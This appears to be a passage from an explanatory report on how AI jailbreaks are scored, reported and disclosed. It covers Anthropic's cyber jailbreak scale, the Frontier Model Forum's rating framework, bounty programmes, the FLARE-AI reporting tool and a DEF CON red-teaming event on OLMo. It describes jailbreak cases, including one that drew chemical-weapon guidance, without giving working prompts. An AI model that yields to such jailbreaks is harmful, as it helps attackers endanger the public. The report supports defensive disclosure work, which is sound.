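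Anthropic's partners provide a partial check. Amazon, whose researchers made the disputed report, is helping to draft the scale. But the partners also build or sell AI models and would all benefit from a scale that rarely produces a high rating.

Resilient Cyber favours moving the work to an organisation such as OWASP, which is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System for a wider range of flaws. Its author discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and people from several US government agencies also belong to the project, so moving the work there would broaden control of the scale without excluding the companies.

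Agreement between raters matters as much as their independence. Anthropic does not appear to have tested whether different people give the same jailbreak the same rating. Under the scale's wording, raters could disagree about what counts as "significantly" speeding up an expert and which attacks count as distinct. Staff at Anthropic, Amazon, Google and CAISI could easily check this by scoring the same twenty reports separately and comparing the results, paying particular attention to cases near zero.

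Even a consistent rating can mislead if people use it to judge things it doesn't measure. Resilient Cyber cites experience with CVSS, the scoring system for ordinary software flaws on which Anthropic's proposal is partly modelled. CVSS scores give little indication of whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced rules that made federal bodies prioritise repairs by CVSS score with a decision procedure that considers such facts.

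Resilient Cyber wants a jailbreak scale to include similar context, such as what data the model can reach and what it can do without supervision. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less worrying than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. But this context matters mainly when the attacker targets somebody else's system. In the Fable 5 case, the attacker would be a customer using his own account and tools, and what matters is how much the model helps him. Whether criminals are already using the technique seems a more important omission here. Anthropic mentions active use as one feature of the most severe class of jailbreak, but not as one of the four factors.

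### Jailbreaks on other subjects

Anthropic designed the scale for cybersecurity, where capability gain is comparatively easy to test. A company can give the same code to several models and see which find the flaw. It can also run an exploit against a test machine and know within minutes whether it works.

Biology has no such test, because nobody can responsibly try out the pathogen advice. Raters would have to rely on expert opinion, and their scores would probably vary more than those of security engineers who can run the code.

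A scale for biology would also need a new definition of breadth. Scoring zero for a technique that works on only one vulnerability makes sense when most vulnerabilities affect a limited number of systems and can be fixed. But a jailbreak that gave reliable help with only one pathogen could still contribute to an epidemic, and a software update couldn't protect the people at risk. Raters could use their discretion to raise the level, as with Log4Shell, but a scale shouldn't need an exception for the main case it covers.

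The CJS scale does not cover every harm that people commit with computers. Anthropic's cyber classifiers exclude scams and fraud that involve no malware or other cyberattack, so the scale does not apply to a swindler who gets a chatbot to write a fake letter from a bank. Someone could build a similar scale for fraud, using existing scam letters as the baseline, but the capability gain would usually be small even though the number of victims might be large.

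### The programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit potential cyber jailbreaks of the model. In its announcements, Anthropic invited researchers to submit findings "for our review" but mentioned no reward, so it is unclear whether the programme pays. By contrast, the company advertises up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology.

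*Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, calls the programme a bug bounty and contrasts it with OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks. The post gives no payment amounts either. HackerOne also hosts programmes that pay nothing, so using that platform doesn't show whether this one pays.

The programme still differs from the exclusions at Google and Microsoft, because it treats a cyber jailbreak with no victim as a matter for security staff. Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock. It also promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It set no deadlines for the lower levels.

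A clear reporting channel might have changed what happened in June. Amazon's finding reached the government within three days of the launch, before Anthropic and officials had agreed on what it showed. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least have argued about a specific score. They might still have disagreed, because the government may have been worried about what the technique could do next, while Anthropic was describing what it had done so far.

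### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Other companies do not appear to have adopted the CJS scale itself, but in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a very similar one, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, also for cybersecurity. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's earlier document "strikingly similar" but says it could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the new one. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, so some influence seems very likely.

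The Forum uses nearly the same four factors, which it calls capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. It scores each from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The combined rating runs from low to critical.

It also gave the first factor, capability gain, more influence over the rating. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores. If that means a small gain limits the final rating, it would largely fix a problem in Anthropic's draft, where a jailbreak with a gain of 1 could be rated near the top on breadth and ease alone.

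Some of the definitions are also easier to apply. A jailbreak gets the full 3 for capability gain if the model performs about as well in cyberattacks as it would with no safeguards. A company can test this by comparing its jailbroken model with a version that has no safeguards. The jailbreak gets 3 for scope if it works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as discovering vulnerabilities and writing malware.

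The baseline still changes, and it includes the black market, so getting a model to flood a website with traffic scores zero if the model does no better than the illegal services that already sell such attacks. The Forum stresses that a zero does not make a jailbreak harmless, and that companies should handle it through their ordinary policies and security ratings. This is better than calling it "informational", which suggests that nobody needs to do anything.

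Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and take public comments until 21 December 2026. Until then, the Forum advises people not to rely on the ratings, according to Tom's Hardware.

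## Proposals for reporting jailbreaks outside security bounties

Companies pay nothing for most jailbreaks of their models, but some of the people who find them still want to report them. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, complained in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that this is often hard to do safely. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address xAI gives for problems with its models. His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

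Researchers break developers' usage policies when they try to get harmful answers out of a model. Safe harbour may not protect them, because the security programmes that offer it often exclude jailbreaks. If they report a jailbreak anyway, the developer grades it against an unpublished rubric and decides whether and when to fix it. Gleave says developers dispute severity and set their own timetables even with FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for several of them.

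These complaints concern reporting channels, legal protection and payment. Someone who finds a jailbreak by accident may only want to tell the right person. A student who tests models regularly may care more about keeping their account, and a professional who spends weeks on the work will probably want to be paid.

Researchers outside the biology bounties have some ways to report a chemical or biological jailbreak to developers, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they have none. In August 2024 Anthropic gave an email address where anyone could send reports about model safety. OpenAI has a feedback form, and Microsoft has accepted such reports through its security portal. But an address is of little use if nobody replies, as happened at xAI.

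### What developers offered in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what seven developers offered for universal jailbreaks. It listed only Anthropic as paying for them, although OpenAI announced its first biology bounty the same month. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a newer comparison, with evidence up to 3 June. The last column below also includes two changes from July 2026, OpenAI's higher reward and Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks.

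| Developer | July 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak | Up to $35,000 in biology, plus a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | Early access for some safety researchers, with no payments announced | Up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology |
| Google DeepMind | Jailbreaks excluded from Google's abuse bounty | Jailbreaks excluded from Google's AI bounty |
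| Meta | Privacy and security flaws only | Privacy and security flaws only |
| xAI | None | Security bounty that excludes model behaviour |
| DeepSeek | None | No public bounty found |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | None | No public bounty found |

The 2026 index also covers Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, and lists no public bounty at either. The Future of Life Institute writes in the index's summary that Meta's bounties cover "catastrophic risk factors", but lists only privacy and security in the detailed table. The table is probably right, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks.

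The main change in a year is that OpenAI has joined Anthropic in paying for jailbreaks. Anthropic's cyber programme is the most open of the new arrangements. According to AI Frontiers, it pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because of outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension. That may be true, but Anthropic also has a better reason to keep biological jailbreaks secret than cyber ones, because software companies can repair the flaws that a cyber jailbreak exposes.

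Smaller companies offer fewer ways to report jailbreaks. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection. The 27% must refer to some or all of the 48 companies whose policies mention AI flaws, because 27% of the whole sample would be 71 companies, which is more than 48.

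They also compared the policies with a database of AI incidents, most of which concerned unsafe content rather than technical flaws. This suggests that companies often exclude the most common kind of harm. But the database relies on reports from journalists, users and researchers, who are more likely to notice a shocking answer than a stolen model.

### Four immediate changes and a clearinghouse

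In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to make four changes now, including narrowing their confidentiality agreements. Researchers still couldn't publish full prompts or harmful answers, but they could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. They could also report the flaw to governments and to other developers whose models share it. Anthropic's biology bounty, by contrast, forbids participants from disclosing even fixed jailbreaks without permission.

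Developers would also publish their severity rubrics in enough detail for an expert to judge whether a finding qualifies. Ideally, a researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so. In biology, developers would need to publish the criteria without the answer key, which could help someone make a weapon.

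The other two changes are to accept reports on many kinds of harm all year, and to share jailbreak data and fixes regularly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the companies use it.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work. It would check researchers' identities and grade all reports by one rubric, with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and give the developers limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The researcher would get public credit and a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how often each model was jailbroken, how severely, and how long the fixes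 took.

The model is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of ordinary software flaws since 1988. A jailbreak clearinghouse would have a harder job, because it would need biologists as well as engineers and would hold working attacks on many of the most capable models. Developers also have a reason to resist the simultaneous notice to governments, since Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 soon after US officials heard about a jailbreak. But independent grading would solve a real problem, which is that a developer currently decides how embarrassing a report about its own product should be. (FAR.AI could plausibly be hired to do some of this grading, though the article doesn't suggest it.)

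### One report for several developers

The same jailbreak often works on models from several companies. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with safe harbour, and a system for coordinating reports of flaws that affect several developers. A researcher would write one report, and every affected company would get it in a form its staff could use.

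Some of the same people have since built a tool for this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) begins by comparing 12 existing reporting systems. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Most forms asked for the model's name. They didn't ask for its exact version or whether the person had used it through a website or another company's product, though developers said they needed to know both. There was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors.

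FLARE-AI is a web form that accepts any flaw in any general-purpose AI system. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. They can then download the report in a machine-readable format or choose who should receive it.

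Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. Their reporting tool, FLARE-AI, was still a demonstration when they released it on 1 July 2026, and it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. They have yet to show that it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

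The tool could also make triage worse. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as anything that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. That definition covers a jailbreak that produces an obscene limerick as well as one that produces advice on pathogens. If one person can send a trivial or invented report to 12 companies with a few clicks, 12 teams have to read it. Google and the maintainers of curl have already had trouble with large numbers of poor reports, so recipients would need good filters.

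The UK government's advice focuses more on the people who receive reports. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covers how far ordinary disclosure practice could help with AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two bodies want each programme to have a clear scope and to start only after the developer has looked for weaknesses itself and dealt with them. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique identifiers like those Microsoft asked for at its 2026 Copilot event.

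The two bodies also warned that triage could take a lot of work. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that developers need mature security management first, or they might mishandle the reports. The questions the two bodies left open included how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

### The OLMo experiment

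An event at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tested some of these ideas in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool, an average of $37 per report.

The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". They wrote a model card, a document that combined OLMo's test results with a description of what the model was supposed to do. A report had to show, with enough evidence, that the model's behaviour contradicted the card and that the contradiction mattered. Participants therefore didn't have to show that anyone had been harmed or that a security boundary had been crossed. The organisers deliberately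 made the card's claims too ambitious so that there would be plenty of flaws to find.

This definition helps account for the randomness of language models. Every filter sometimes fails, so a single harmful answer may reveal nothing new. The reviewers wanted evidence of a systematic failure. For example, suppose the model card lists a filter's miss rate for harmful prompts as 2%. If a researcher tries 100 representative prompts and two get through, the result matches the listed rate. If ten or more get through, the researcher has very probably found a flaw, because that would happen only about once in 29,000 such tests if the listed rate were correct.

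A researcher could fake such a result by leaving out the prompts that the filter blocked. The organisers prevented this by recording every prompt and answer. However, the recorded prompts may still be unrepresentative. Someone who uses only prompts designed to defeat the filter learns little about how often it fails on ordinary ones, so the card would need to state which kind of prompt its figure covers.

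Many participants sent in single jailbreaks on the first day, so the reviewers changed the rules that day to pay $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. The $50 awards encouraged people to mass-produce jailbreaks, and by the end of the day jailbreaks no longer qualified for them. This supports OpenAI's worry about cost, because even a small reward for individual jailbreaks attracted more of them than the reviewers wanted. It also suggests paying only for general failures.

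One security engineer was frustrated by both the original standard and the later change, but kept going and earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. His earnings included two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. This is only their judgement about one person, but it shows why a programme might want small rewards for beginners, with a limit on how many each person can collect.

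The organisers had also planned the event in only three months and assembled the reporting system from four pieces of software. Participants couldn't label answers as safe or unsafe, and many didn't know what a good report looked like until staff explained it in person. Each report needed something like a small scientific peer review, and some reviews required knowledge of law or chemistry. The reviewers sent most reports back at the first check.

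They also discovered that the filter was set up more permissively than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of returning a refusal itself, which made jailbreaks easier. The participants hadn't been told about this. A report based on the model alone could have blamed OLMo for a problem in how the organisers had connected it to the filter.

A more basic weakness of the definition is that a developer can remove a flaw by changing the document. The card implied that OLMo was suitable for legal advice, but one participant showed that it readily gave such advice and that some of it was wrong. The organisers responded by adding a warning to the card. That may help a careful user who reads it, but a similar warning about pathogen advice would not protect people at risk from an epidemic. A developer could also avoid most reports by promising very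 little. For dangerous jailbreaks, someone other than the developer needs to set at least part of the standard.

### Safe harbour for jailbreak research

Developers could offer testers legal protection without paying them. McGregor and colleagues want safe harbour for independent testing even where a company has no formal reporting programme. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of those that don't. That works out at roughly 54 companies, or a fifth of their sample.

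Some of those clauses may not cover jailbreaks, because they protect only researchers who follow the programme's rules, and those rules may exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI's early rules avoided this problem by extending safe harbour to research on model behaviour. HackerOne has separate entries for ordinary safe harbour and AI safe harbour. In its record of a disclosure programme that Anthropic has since closed, the ordinary entry is "true" and the AI entry is blank. Researchers would be unwise to assume that ordinary safe harbour includes AI safe harbour, although a blank entry isn't a refusal.

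The best objection to a broad safe harbour is that developers such as OpenAI rely on banning people who try to jailbreak their models. If a developer promised never to ban anyone doing research, criminals would claim to be researchers. Developers could reduce this problem by protecting only researchers who register in advance and use a designated account. The clearinghouse's identity checks could serve the same purpose, though they would exclude people who want to remain anonymous or who find a jailbreak before registering.

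A company's promise also can't override criminal law. Possessing sexual images of children can be illegal even for someone who only wants to report that a model produced them. FLARE-AI therefore directs those reporters to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting their material.

### Whether to publish, and when

Researchers who find ordinary software flaws often give the company a few months to fix them before publishing their findings. This pressures the company and lets customers know what to fix. Anthropic says in its ordinary security bounty that it fully supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities publicly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to restore a similar arrangement for jailbreaks, because they think current confidentiality agreements protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public.

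A published jailbreak can be much easier to use than a published software flaw, since an attacker may only have to copy some text. The developer may also have no complete fix by the disclosure deadline. Customers can turn off faulty software, but the possible victims of a biological attack can't protect themselves by reading about a jailbreak, so publishing the details would mostly help attackers.

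McGregor and colleagues recognise that disclosing a jailbreak warns the people who build on a model but also gives attackers a guide. The proposal in AI Frontiers partly deals with this by keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential. That works well if the exact wording matters, but if the method is a simple idea, even a general description might be enough for someone else to recreate it. McGregor and colleagues' experiment can't settle the conflict, because it concerned a model whose weights were already public.

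Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's view that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. They cite methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. A deadline is reasonable if such repairs usually work, but if attackers can easily find variants, a developer could meet it and still be vulnerable when the jailbreak's description is published.

For the most dangerous jailbreaks, publishing the clearinghouse's statistics seems a better way to put pressure on developers than publishing individual methods. If one company took 90 days to repair serious jailbreaks and its rivals took five, customers and governments could see the difference without learning how any of the jailbreaks worked. For less dangerous jailbreaks, publishing the method after a deadline seems worth the risk, since other researchers could check the repair and look for similar weaknesses.

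Keeping everything secret is also risky, because researchers who dislike the terms may post their jailbreaks online before the developer knows about them. AI Frontiers quotes a user of Hacker News, a technology forum, who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but felt that signing a confidentiality agreement was "a lot to ask".

Developers may also avoid reports because they fear liability. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that companies might not want to document risks, because victims could later use the records to prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who cite this warning, suggest it might explain some of the silence researchers encounter. They have no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence, which an overworked or disorganised safety team could also cause.

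### Which proposals need a bounty

Developers could adopt most of these proposals without paying for reports. FLARE-AI pays nothing, and neither standard reports nor safe harbour requires a bounty. According to Rowe, the UK bodies have separate names for "Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes" and "Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes". The clearinghouse would pay rewards, but it could receive, grade and pass on reports without doing so. It would still need money for staff, as would any company that took its reports seriously.

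Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to pay for jailbreak reports. They cite an earlier warning from Anthropic that, without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. A bounty would have to be large to compete with black-market buyers, and someone willing to sell to criminals could perhaps collect the bounty as well. The stronger argument for paying is that finding a serious jailbreak can take weeks of skilled work, which few people would do unpaid.

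If a company only wants to hear about jailbreaks that people have already found, it can offer a monitored reporting channel and a clear safe harbour. That would have given Barton-Cooper somewhere to send his chemical weapons report and someone to answer it, without committing xAI to pay for every jailbreak that merely produces rude text.
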